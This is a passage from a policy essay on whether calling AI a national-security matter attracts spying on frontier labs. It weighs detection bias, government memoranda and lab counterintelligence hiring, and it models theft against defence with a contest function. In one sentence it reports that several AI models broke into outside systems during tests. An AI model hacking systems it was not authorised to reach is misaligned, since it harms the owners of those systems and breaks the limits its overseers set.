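Lost access probably explains some of the distillation. OpenAI began blocking connections from China to its developer service in July 2024, and the agencies say the campaigns have run since at least late 2024, though some may have started before the block. The block gave companies an obvious reason to open fake accounts, just as a country has a reason to steal technology it can't buy. But the terms of service prohibited training rival models on the outputs anyway, so some of the deception would have happened without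 the block. Lost access also can't explain why Ding's thefts began, since they started before the chip controls.

This explanation only partly conflicts with the claim about rhetoric. Officials who believe that AI will decide the fate of nations are more likely to restrict its sale. If Chinese hackers are responding to those restrictions, then securitization has contributed to the spying through the policies it encouraged, even if nobody in Beijing paid attention to the speeches.

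Better detection could make spying appear to rise when it hasn't. The number of reported cases is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that defenders notice and the share of those that they disclose. Suppose spies make 100 attempts a year, and defenders notice 10 percent of them and disclose 20 percent of what they notice. The public hears of two cases. If defenders later notice 30 percent and disclose 60 percent, the public hears of 18 cases from the same 100 attempts. The labs have become more watchful. They have recruited from American intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), and OpenAI used its own models to work out where the recording device came from.

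Disclosure has changed at least as much. OpenAI did not tell the FBI or the public about the 2023 intrusion, and outsiders learned of it more than a year later. In 2026 it reported the recording device to the FBI and confirmed the incident to the press within two weeks of the discovery. The 2026 case involved an arrest, which makes secrecy harder, but whether there is an arrest partly depends on whether the company is willing to call in the FBI.

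A lab can also benefit from publicity, because accusing Chinese competitors can help it win government support or tighter controls on them. In February 2026 OpenAI sent its accusations of distillation to a House committee in a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Eleven days later Anthropic published its own accusations, which Fox News had obtained beforehand and presented as a story about China getting around export controls. Anthropic also told prospective investors that people with false identities had applied for its jobs, but a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can identify.

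Officials have their own reasons to announce spying. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, implied that the recording device had national security implications, though the complaint didn't allege spying. At a House hearing in June, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency described a vast Chinese campaign to steal commercial secrets (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). A count of announcements therefore partly measures how much companies and officials want to announce, though this doesn't mean that they invented anything.

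The cases give little support to the idea that rhetoric led to more spying on AI labs. The value of the technology explains the attempts to steal it well, and better detection and more disclosure could explain much of the apparent increase in attempts. Only the TA419 emails look like a response to something Americans said, and changes in policy explain those emails about as well.

### Data that could separate the explanations

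The labs already hold some of the necessary evidence in their security logs. The logs would need to record attempted intrusions with the same sensors and definitions over several years, so that researchers didn't mistake better detection for more spying. Researchers could then compare attempts in the weeks after a speech with attempts in the weeks after a launch. Trump's order of 29 September 2026, for example, renamed AI without changing what any model could do or who could buy it. If serious attempts jumped that October at labs that had released nothing new, that would be decent evidence that rhetoric had an effect. Researchers would still have to allow for the voluntary safety accord that companies signed the same day.

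Comparing targets would also help. If attacks rose just as fast at a European lab that had similar models but that American politicians rarely mentioned, the models' value would be a better explanation than securitization. Researchers could test the effect of lost access by comparing users in countries that a lab had just cut off with users in countries it still served. They would also need to know what intruders searched for once inside.

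The labs would have to share all this with a trusted body on the same terms, including spying attempts that embarrass them. Otherwise researchers would study only what each company chose to publish.

Documents from Chinese agencies or their contractors would be more valuable than any of these comparisons. In February 2024 someone leaked internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor with ties to the company behind TA415. A similar leak that included dated orders could show when a Chinese agency first asked for material from an American AI lab, and perhaps what reason it gave. A single order that cited an American speech would be better evidence than years of logs, though an official might have cited the speech only to justify something the agency already wanted.

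## What security framing has done to protect the labs

Even if framing AI as a security issue attracts some extra spies, the labs could still be safer overall if it also brings them better protection. By December 2026, this framing had been followed by two presidential memorandums, a voluntary accord and a good deal of hiring. None of the government's documents required a lab to defend itself against foreign spies, and outside reviewers doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic could keep out a capable state.

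### The case for an early alarm

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the strongest case for raising the alarm. Suppose that serious security would slow a lab's research by 10 percent. A lab that accepted the slowdown alone would fall behind its American competitors, so each lab has a reason to delay. The country would still be better off if every lab accepted it, because a lead that grows 10 percent more slowly is worth more than one that spies erase as fast as it grows. Labs also have a reason to spend too little on security because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company that lost it.

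Aschenbrenner also thinks that only a government can stop a determined state. A company can't threaten a leaker with prison, vet its staff as intensively as a government can, or match what the NSA knows about how states attack. He cites a security expert's estimate that China would probably still get the weights of an AGI if it made them its top priority, even after a private crash effort to secure them. The expert thought that reducing the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project. That is one unnamed person's judgement, although RAND's researchers also doubted that companies could reach the highest security levels alone.

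The last part of the argument is that defences against a state take years to build, because they need new hardware and redesigned data centres that engineers would have to test and improve. Training methods need protection even sooner than weights, because researchers are inventing the important ones now. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese leaders probably didn't yet grasp what AGI would mean and so weren't trying their hardest to steal it. American labs therefore only had to stay ahead of the spying they faced at the time. They could start by copying the security practices of secretive trading firms, then add stricter measures with the government's help as the spying grew.

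If this is right, warnings have to come before there is evidence of all-out spying, so the few cases recorded so far don't count against the argument. That also makes the argument hard to test.

Publishing the argument risked alerting those rivals, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged. The essay estimated that the labs' secret methods would be worth at least as much to China as having ten times more computing power, predicted that the most important ones would leak within the next 12 to 24 months, and suggested that a spy could pick them up at San Francisco parties or through office windows. A competent intelligence service probably already knew to look through windows. The estimated value and the timeline were more informative, because they came from someone who had worked at OpenAI and couldn't be checked by testing a product.

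Aschenbrenner's historical example also favours a quieter method. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. He also appealed to President Roosevelt, through a letter that Albert Einstein signed, but he didn't try to alarm the public. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists, misled by their own faulty measurement, chose heavy water instead, and Aschenbrenner says this doomed their project. Historians dispute how much the error mattered.

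The best reply is that Szilard needed to persuade only a small group, whereas a few private letters can't get a law through Congress or win over several companies with thousands of employees. But this justifies public alarm only if the alarm leads to rules or help that private lobbying couldn't have obtained.

### Noticing a company before Beijing does

In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith of the Hudson Institute think tank argued to the House Intelligence Committee in 2026 that a company crosses a "counterintelligence threshold" when its technology becomes important enough for Chinese intelligence to want. A start-up can cross it within months, when a prototype suddenly works. Washington has no systematic way of noticing, and officials too often find out because the company wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion, while China's intelligence collectors are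 looking for such companies.

Feith wants the intelligence agencies to lead a formal effort to find these companies first. The government would offer each one threat intelligence, a named counterintelligence contact, a voluntary security assessment and advice on insiders. Companies that received classified information or sensitive contracts could face stronger obligations.

Much of this could happen out of public view, which would help with the attention problem. A discreet visit could help an obscure supplier without drawing the attention that a published list of companies over the threshold would bring. This approach would help OpenAI and Anthropic less, because every foreign intelligence service already knows about them. For these labs, Feith proposes that the government provide classified warnings and help with vetting in exchange for their meeting "serious standards" for access, monitoring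 and incident response.

Feith also sensibly judges alarm by the response it produces. He argued that the Soviet satellite Sputnik mattered because America responded by funding science and creating new institutions. He thinks the contest with China has mostly produced "Sputnik warnings without a Sputnik response". His testimony opens with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which a model stolen from an American lab helps China knock out US forces in the Pacific. The help he requests for companies, such as a named contact at the FBI, is far more modest, and it is hard to see why the case for it needs such a scenario.

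### What the government delivered

The most detailed instructions about spying on AI companies came in October 2024. In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), the president gave the agencies two main tasks:

- Within 90 days, White House and intelligence staff were to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies identify foreign threats to AI companies and chipmakers.
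- Within 180 days, the director of national intelligence's office was to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the likeliest ways that foreigners could disrupt or compromise them.

Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) adds that the memorandum made rivals' operations against the AI sector a top intelligence priority and directed agencies to give developers timely warnings. These were substantive counterintelligence measures, but they required nothing of the labs. In the provision with the most power over private business, Biden directed the committee reviewing foreign investments to consider, as appropriate, whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or other valuable know-how.

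Both deadlines fell after Biden left office, the first by two days. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the new memorandum is about getting AI to soldiers and spies faster. One paragraph gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff and better security at data centres.

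This list is close to what Aschenbrenner and Feith wanted from the government, except that any lab may decline. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump was willing to use compulsion, but to protect the government's own access to AI rather than to protect the labs from spies. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system that the military depends on.

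Trump also told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies that threaten American security or competitiveness. This bears on whether security framing creates more spying, because a government that treats AI as a security matter openly made it a higher priority for its own spies. The order doesn't show that another country's speeches caused the change, but it makes it more plausible that Beijing would give similar orders for its own reasons.

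The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained less about espionage. It recommended that security agencies work with leading developers to help them protect their inventions from hackers and insiders, and it called for standards for high-security data centres that the military and intelligence agencies would use. Feith praised the plan's principle that American AI infrastructure should contain no technology from foreign adversaries, which addresses sabotage and surveillance through equipment. The plan guides federal agencies but creates no duties for companies.

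The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is mostly about controlling their own models, rather than protecting the labs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The hacking that the accord addresses is by the models themselves, several of which had broken into outside systems during tests. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

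Officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will also aim to meet by 31 January. Better monitoring might also catch an intruder using a lab's own model to move around its network. But an outside auditor that can inspect unreleased models is one more organisation for spies to approach.

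| Measure | Does it address foreign spying? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 memorandum | Yes, in one section | On federal agencies, until June 2026 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes, in a few recommendations | Not on companies |
| June 2026 memorandum | Yes, mainly in one paragraph | On federal agencies; labs may decline to take part |
| September 2026 accord | Only incidentally; it is about model safety | No |
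| Labs' own hiring, vetting and office controls | Yes | On their staff, for as long as each company keeps the rules |

The government may have helped the labs in ways that are not public. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex, Trump ordered one for his, and neither administration would announce which lab it had warned about which hacker. The public documents are therefore better evidence of the labs' obligations than of the help they received.

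Former national security officials were critical of US counterintelligence. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that it had "lagged way behind". He blamed the years after the September 11 attacks, when counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American companies. If he is right, the successful securitization of terrorism weakened the country's defences against espionage. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the committee that counterintelligence needed rethinking because the government no longer holds all the important secrets. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, also said that private companies were now among the targets.

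Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) points out that recent executive orders on quantum computing gave the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific work to protect quantum research from foreign spies. The White House had told agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but it had set up no dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum. Politicians talk about AI far more than quantum computing, so the amount of alarm is a poor predictor of the amount of protection. Part of the reason may be that the government funds much quantum research and can attach conditions to the money, whereas frontier labs raise most of their money from investors.

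### What the labs did for themselves

The labs have done more than the government has required. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

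These are large increases from a low base. The companies were also growing quickly, so the figures don't show that counterintelligence makes up a larger share of their staff. A former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeded supply, so the labs may be hiring some of them away from the government.

Labs have also acted against insiders and human spying, which RAND's experts ranked as the top danger to training methods. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", and in August 2025 it put an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years in charge of corporate security, as Constantin reports. Public and private meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Anthropic has staff who watch for insider risks, and told the Financial Times that it strictly vets its personnel. At Meta, the superintelligence lab has its own building, and even senior vice-presidents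 need approval to visit.

It is unclear how much of this is due to security framing. OpenAI now describes protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance", so the language has at least reached its press statements. But any company with secrets this valuable would hire guards, and finding a recording device in a conference room is a stronger reason to do so than political rhetoric. The spending also slightly weakens Aschenbrenner's claim about incentives, because labs will pay for some security out of self-interest, though his claim was about the expensive measures that slow research.

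Security reviews suggest that those expensive measures are still missing. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that the reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, enough to stop criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

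But Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and that somebody should require them to.

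An attacker doesn't always need a state's resources. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Breaking into a lab falls far short of copying a model's weights, but this happened more than two years after Aschenbrenner warned that labs had the security of start-ups, and after nearly two years of official talk about winning the AI race.

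### What vaccine makers got in 2020

Developing a COVID-19 vaccine was another race for a technology that governments considered vital, and private companies did much of the work. On 15 May 2020 President Trump launched Operation Warp Speed, a federal programme to speed up vaccine development, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. If national projects like this attract spies, the spying should have followed the launch.

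The targeting of vaccine research began before Operation Warp Speed launched on 15 May 2020. The Justice Department later charged two Chinese hackers with, among other things, probing the networks of American biotech companies in late January. One of those companies had announced its vaccine research less than a week before. British and American agencies warned on 5 May that hackers were targeting medical research, and the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named China on 13 May. Reporters had revealed the programme's name in late April, three months after the probing.

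The order of events suggests that the programme wasn't what first drew spies to vaccine research, though the programme may have made them try harder. In July, Britain, the United States and Canada accused Russian hackers of targeting vaccine developers too, but by then the vaccines were further along and more worth stealing. The January case suggests that a company's own announcement can be enough to attract attention.

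The NSA and CISA quickly gave vaccine makers in the programme information about threats and helped them find weaknesses in their networks. Officials did not need to present China as a mortal enemy to arrange this, because the effort was directed against the disease. The government was also already paying for development and buying doses in advance, which gave officials a working relationship with each company and something to bargain with. The protection did not extend to outside organisations that held vaccine documents, a limit that also matters for AI. In December 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, which was reviewing the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, and got documents about it.

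The comparison with vaccine companies supports government help more than public alarm, but it is limited because those companies needed protection only for months. Secrecy about a vaccine loses much of its value once the vaccine is approved and on sale. A frontier lab's need for protection continues because it starts work on its next model before releasing the last one.

### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

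Some of the harm from security framing falls on the labs' own researchers. Biden's 2024 memorandum acknowledged that the American AI industry depends substantially on scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who moved to the United States. If a campaign against spies drives these people away, they take their knowledge with them, and a rival can hire them legally.

The best evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that began in November 2018. It came to include many cases against university researchers accused of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations, and several collapsed. The department ended the campaign in February 2022, conceding that the initiative had helped create a perception of bias. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Some 61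 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Judging by the affiliations on published papers, the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving American institutions was also rising, and it rose faster after 2018.

The departures are stronger evidence than the survey, because thinking about leaving is easier than leaving and frightened people may have been more likely to respond. But departures began rising before the initiative, and the pandemic and better-funded jobs in China also gave people reasons to go. The study covered academics, whereas researchers at frontier labs earn far more and have much more to give up. The campaign probably drove some scientists out, but it can't be blamed for every departure.

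Rivals are ready to benefit if suspicion drives researchers away. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. His account is hearsay. Such offers are legal, however, and a researcher who feels under suspicion is presumably more likely to answer one.

The arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI in October 2026 revived the argument. Sexton (2026), in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, a piece on the conservative site HotAir, used the arrest to raise a question about foreign employees in general. According to its summary, OpenAI had uncovered a spy, although prosecutors had not charged the engineer with espionage.

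Insider risk is real, as the theft at Google shows. Anthropic has also warned investors that state-backed actors could pressure its staff after they join. Such pressure is likely to work best on someone whose parents or siblings live within that state's reach, so a lab can't ignore foreign ties altogether, even if it trusts every employee's intentions. An employee with family at risk is also a potential victim, and will report a threat only if doing so won't end their career.

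Feith's testimony suggests a better way to screen people. Labs would look at privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, while protecting civil liberties. A rule based on birthplace would burden thousands of loyal employees and miss anyone born in an approved country who needed money or wanted revenge. It would also do little to protect executives from approaches by foreign agents. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that these approaches often begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and that an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen by the time security staff object.

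Security language can also work in immigrants' favour. In the 2024 memorandum that ordered agencies to watch for foreign spies, Biden also declared that helping highly skilled noncitizens enter and work in the United States was "a national security priority". Trump's June 2026 replacement offers help with vetting staff but contains no such statement.

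## A model of the trade-off between attention and protection

Calling AI a matter of national survival may bring a lab both more spying and more protection. A simple economic model can show how much the protection must improve to offset the extra spying. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a lab's secrets are worth to a foreign government or how strong the lab's defences are. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, analysed nearly the same model for terrorist attacks and also offered it only for qualitative insight.

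### How much effort a theft is worth

Suppose a foreign intelligence service values a lab's secret at V. It puts effort a into stealing the secret, at a cost of c per unit, against a defence of strength d. Its chance of success is a/(a + d), so it needs 25 units of effort for an even chance against a defence of strength 25. A lab that triples its spending on security staff doesn't necessarily triple d.

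The formula is a simple case of what Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, call the workhorse of the economics of conflict. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes it as well suited to cybersecurity investment, where each extra unit of effort helps, but less than the one before.

The service's expected gain is Va/(a + d) − ca. It should keep adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brought in, which happens when Vd/(a + d)² = c. Solving for a gives its best effort:

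a = √(Vd/c) − d

Putting this into the success formula gives the chance of theft:

p = 1 − √(cd/V)

Both results hold only while cd is below V. Once cd reaches V, even the first unit of effort costs at least as much as the service can expect to gain from it, so the service leaves the lab alone. The table shows some cases with c = 1.

| Case | V | d | Effort | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
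| Before the framing | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| V doubles, defence stays the same | 200 | 25 | 46 | 0.65 |
| V and defence both double | 200 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| V doubles, defence quadruples | 200 | 100 | 41 | 0.29 |
| V doubles, defence grows eightfold | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

If V and d both double, spying effort also doubles and the risk of theft stays the same. If V doubles but d quadruples, spying effort rises from 25 to 41 units, yet the lab is much less likely to lose the secret. More targeting can therefore occur alongside less theft. With c fixed, framing protects a lab only if defence grows by a larger factor than perceived value.

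Stronger defences can attract more effort. For a given V, the service's effort rises until d reaches V/4c and falls after that. Zhuang and Bier found the same pattern. An attacker works harder to make up for slightly better defences, and gives up only when the defences become much better. The chance of theft falls as defences improve, even while effort is rising, so a lab that judged its security by counting attempted intrusions could mistake an improvement for a failure.

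The rule about factors holds for any formula in which success depends only on the ratio of effort to defence, but not for every contest. Jia and colleagues also describe a "logit" formula, in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Under that formula, a service that attacks at all would match each extra unit of defence with an extra unit of effort. Better security would make the theft require more effort but no less likely to succeed, until the service gave up altogether.

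AI may also make the defender's task harder. Halving c, the cost of an attack, has the same effect on the chance of theft as doubling V. Bono (2026) argues in *The Adversarial Discount* that AI has sharply lowered the cost of adapting to defences, and that attackers aim their AI at whatever defences they find, which makes those defences less effective. If so, defence would probably have to grow even more than the simple rule suggests.

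### When protection comes late

A speech can raise V within days, while a secure data centre takes years to build. Suppose that a lab trains one frontier model a year and a rival tries once to steal each one. Suppose also that an alarming speech doubles V at once, but defence stays at 25 for two years before it rises to 100.

| Years since the speech | Expected thefts without the speech | Expected thefts with it |
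|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.88 |

The speech leaves the lab worse off for three years and better off from the fourth. Someone who expects AGI within two years should worry most about the delay before the lab benefits, because they believe the models at risk in those two years are the decisive ones. Bono finds that delay does similar harm in a model where both sides keep adjusting. The contest ends in the same state whether the defender invests early or late, but a defender who delays is worse off until then.

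The window would be shorter if the rival were also slow, for example because it needed a year to recruit an insider. Silence can also delay protection. Hausken and Zhuang (2012) modelled the timing of terrorist attacks and gave the example of a defender who can easily get funding immediately after an attack. If a lab would otherwise improve its security only after a serious theft, a warning may still lead to protection sooner.

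### A rival that already knew

A rival may have understood the secret's value all along. If V was already 200, the chance of theft was 0.65 before any speech, and the speech can only add defence. Doubling the defence to 50 cuts the chance of theft to 0.50.

In this case, the rival's effort still rises from 46 to 50, although the rival has learned nothing new about the secret. A jump in attempted intrusions after a speech therefore wouldn't prove that the speech had attracted them, because the lab's better defences could have caused the jump.

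OpenAI and Anthropic are probably close to this case, since foreign governments can test their released models. Attention increases the risk more for an obscure supplier. Suppose a rival values the supplier's secrets at 20 and faces a defence of 25, so it doesn't attack. If a congressional hearing raises the rival's estimate to 100, the chance of theft rises from zero to 0.50.

### A cheaper way to get the same thing

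The service's net gain from its best attempt at theft is (√V − √(cd))². With V at 200 and defence at 100, this is about 17. If the service could gain a net 20 from distillation and had to choose one or the other, it wouldn't attempt the theft. A defence of about 94 would be enough to deter the theft, compared with 200 without the distillation option.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) treats an attacker's alternatives, along with such things as the risk of retaliation, as part of the opportunity cost of an attack. When that cost is low, raising it makes protection more worthwhile, because the defender gains a realistic chance of deterring the attack. When it is already high, attacks are unlikely anyway and extra protection adds little.

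Limiting distillation can also make theft more attractive. If a lab blocked fraudulent accounts and cut the net gain from distillation to 5, theft would become the better option again. In practice a government can pursue both, but theft adds less once its companies have copied some of the model's abilities. The lab's lead may shrink either way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights may still substantially reduce a developer's lead.

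### What visible guards give away

Protection can draw attention. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who must divide resources among sites before an attacker decides where to strike. Only the defender knows how vulnerable each site is. Spending more on a weak site reduces the expected damage if the attacker strikes there, but may also show the attacker that the site is weak.

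Powell's answer depends on whether an extra dollar improves protection more at a weak site than at a strong one. If it doesn't, hiding which sites are weak generally matters more than protecting them, and the defender should allocate resources the same way however weak a site is. If it does, protecting weak sites may be worth the risk of revealing that they are weak.

Bier points out that an attacker can also learn what a defender values by watching what the defender protects. If the government sent counterintelligence officers to just one AI lab, a foreign service might guess that the lab had made a breakthrough. Baumann and Friehe (2013), in *Private protection against crime when property value is private information*, show that this kind of signal can lead property owners to spend too little on security.

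The contest model can show when hiding the protection or spreading it would help. Suppose a lab has two projects, one worth 200 to a rival and the other worth nothing, and the rival doesn't know which is which. The lab has 100 units of defence to allocate.

If the lab openly puts all of its defence on the valuable project, the rival learns which project is valuable and has a 0.29 chance of stealing it. If the lab openly puts 50 units of defence on each project, the rival treats each as worth 100 on average. The chance of losing the valuable project is still 0.29, because the split halves both the expected prize and the defence around it. If the rival finds out which project is valuable despite the split, the chance rises to 0.50.

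Hiding which project is valuable works better here. Suppose the lab puts all 100 units of defence on the valuable project, and the rival knows this but can't tell which project it is. Each project is worth only 100 to the rival on average, and the only one worth stealing has the full defence, so the rival is better off not trying.

Spreading the defence helps if the rival has enough skilled people for only one operation. The rival would pick the worthless project half the time, and the risk would fall to about 0.15. Spreading also makes sense when one measure covers everything. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), Powell considers spending on intelligence and border defence, which can protect every site. A lab's closest equivalent would be vetting all its staff or hiring people who track foreign spies.

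Secrecy helps a defender only under some conditions. According to Zhuang and Bier, a defender with no private information should generally advertise its defences, because moving first, and visibly, lets it influence the attacker's choice. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, found that secrecy or deception can be better when the defender has private information, since a valuable target may then pass for a less interesting one. Baumann, Denter and Friehe (2019), in *Hide or Show?*, are more cautious about secrecy. Their model of thieves and property owners always has an equilibrium with visible defences, but it has one in which all owners hide their defences only under restrictive conditions.

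This points to a mixed approach for a famous lab. The lab loses little by letting rivals see how strong its defences are, since they already know it is valuable. It gains more by concealing which projects, people and suppliers matter most.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers only theft, but a rival that feared losing a race might prefer to sabotage a lab's work. A speech that called AI decisive would make both theft and sabotage more attractive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites proposals to use the threat of sabotage to sustain cooperation between the United States and China on AI. Some defences, such as strict access controls, would help against both, but a lab could reduce theft and still become more exposed to sabotage.

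The model also has just one attacker. If three intelligence services each had an independent 0.29 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.65, the same as for a single service facing the original weak defence. With several labs, better protection at one may also send spies to another. Bono argues that defenders in this position may spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing information about attacks, which would help them all.

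Framing looks better if the attacker's capability is limited. The service in the model can buy any amount of effort at the same price per unit, but a real one may run short of skilled hackers or officers who understand AI. If the modelled service could put no more than 25 units of effort into a lab, doubling V would have no effect, and quadrupling the defence would cut the chance of theft from 0.50 to 0.20. This limit probably matters less for the largest services, which could move people from other targets.

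Finally, the harm from a theft can differ from the thief's gain, which affects how much protection a lab buys. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) distinguishes the cheapest defence that would deter an attack from the defence that a defender would find worth buying. The paper studies attacks on deployed AI systems, but the distinction also matters for theft.

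Suppose that a theft would cost the lab L and that each unit of defence costs it 1. If the lab allows for the rival's response, its total cost is lowest at d = L²c/4V. With L and V both at 100, it would choose a defence of 25, the starting point in the first table. If a speech then doubles V but leaves L unchanged, each unit of defence reduces the chance of theft by less, because the rival is more determined. The lab would save money by cutting its defence to 12.5, and the chance of theft would rise to 0.75. L would have to rise to about 283 before the lab chose a defence of 100. Since outsiders would bear much of the harm, framing is unlikely to produce that level of protection unless someone else pays for it or requires it.

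## Whether a Manhattan Project for AI would be harder to spy on

A Manhattan Project for AI would be the most ambitious way to fund and require the security that labs won't buy on their own. Once its site was ready, a classified programme at a purpose-built location would probably guard model weights better than the labs do now. It would do much less to protect training methods, and it could give a rival a reason to sabotage the work as well as steal it.

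### Three designs under one name

People now routinely compare AI to the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites several examples, including Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Most people who use the name want the government to back advanced AI with money or authority so that America stays ahead of China, but they disagree about who would do the work and how much of it would be secret.

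| Design | Who does the research | What changes for security |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and contracts | Existing companies, in competition | Nothing, unless the contracts require it |
| Joint classified programme | Company researchers, on a site the government guards | Vetting, isolation and counterintelligence for those inside |
| Full state control | Government employees or national laboratories | The same, with the state as owner and employer |

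The congressional commission asked for contracts and priority supplies in 2024. Two months later, *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025), a memo from Eric Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* also proposed leaving companies in charge, but with the government as their security partner.

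In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge "voluntarily" or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, and to work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects such a project to exist by 2027 or 2028.

The most detailed plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris asked, some of them in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. They therefore propose that the Department of Energy supervise security and the chain of command while the labs build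 the models. Investors would keep paying for the research and take the profits from any model that was safe to sell. The government could hardly replace their money, since the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. The government would instead pay for security, which investors have little reason to fund.

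*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers direct government control of AGI development. Some people want public ownership for reasons unrelated to beating China. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the labs into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail commercially. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology with oligarchs. Full government control is probably the least likely design. The workshop report *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* concluded that the government would prefer less coercive options, which let it draw on private talent.

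### The case for a state project

The US government knows little about the labs it would have to defend. Harris and Harris point out that American agencies can't freely spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies can, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more than the US government about what OpenAI has just achieved. The labs don't regularly hear what American agencies know about foreign hackers. A joint programme would bring both kinds of knowledge into one organisation.

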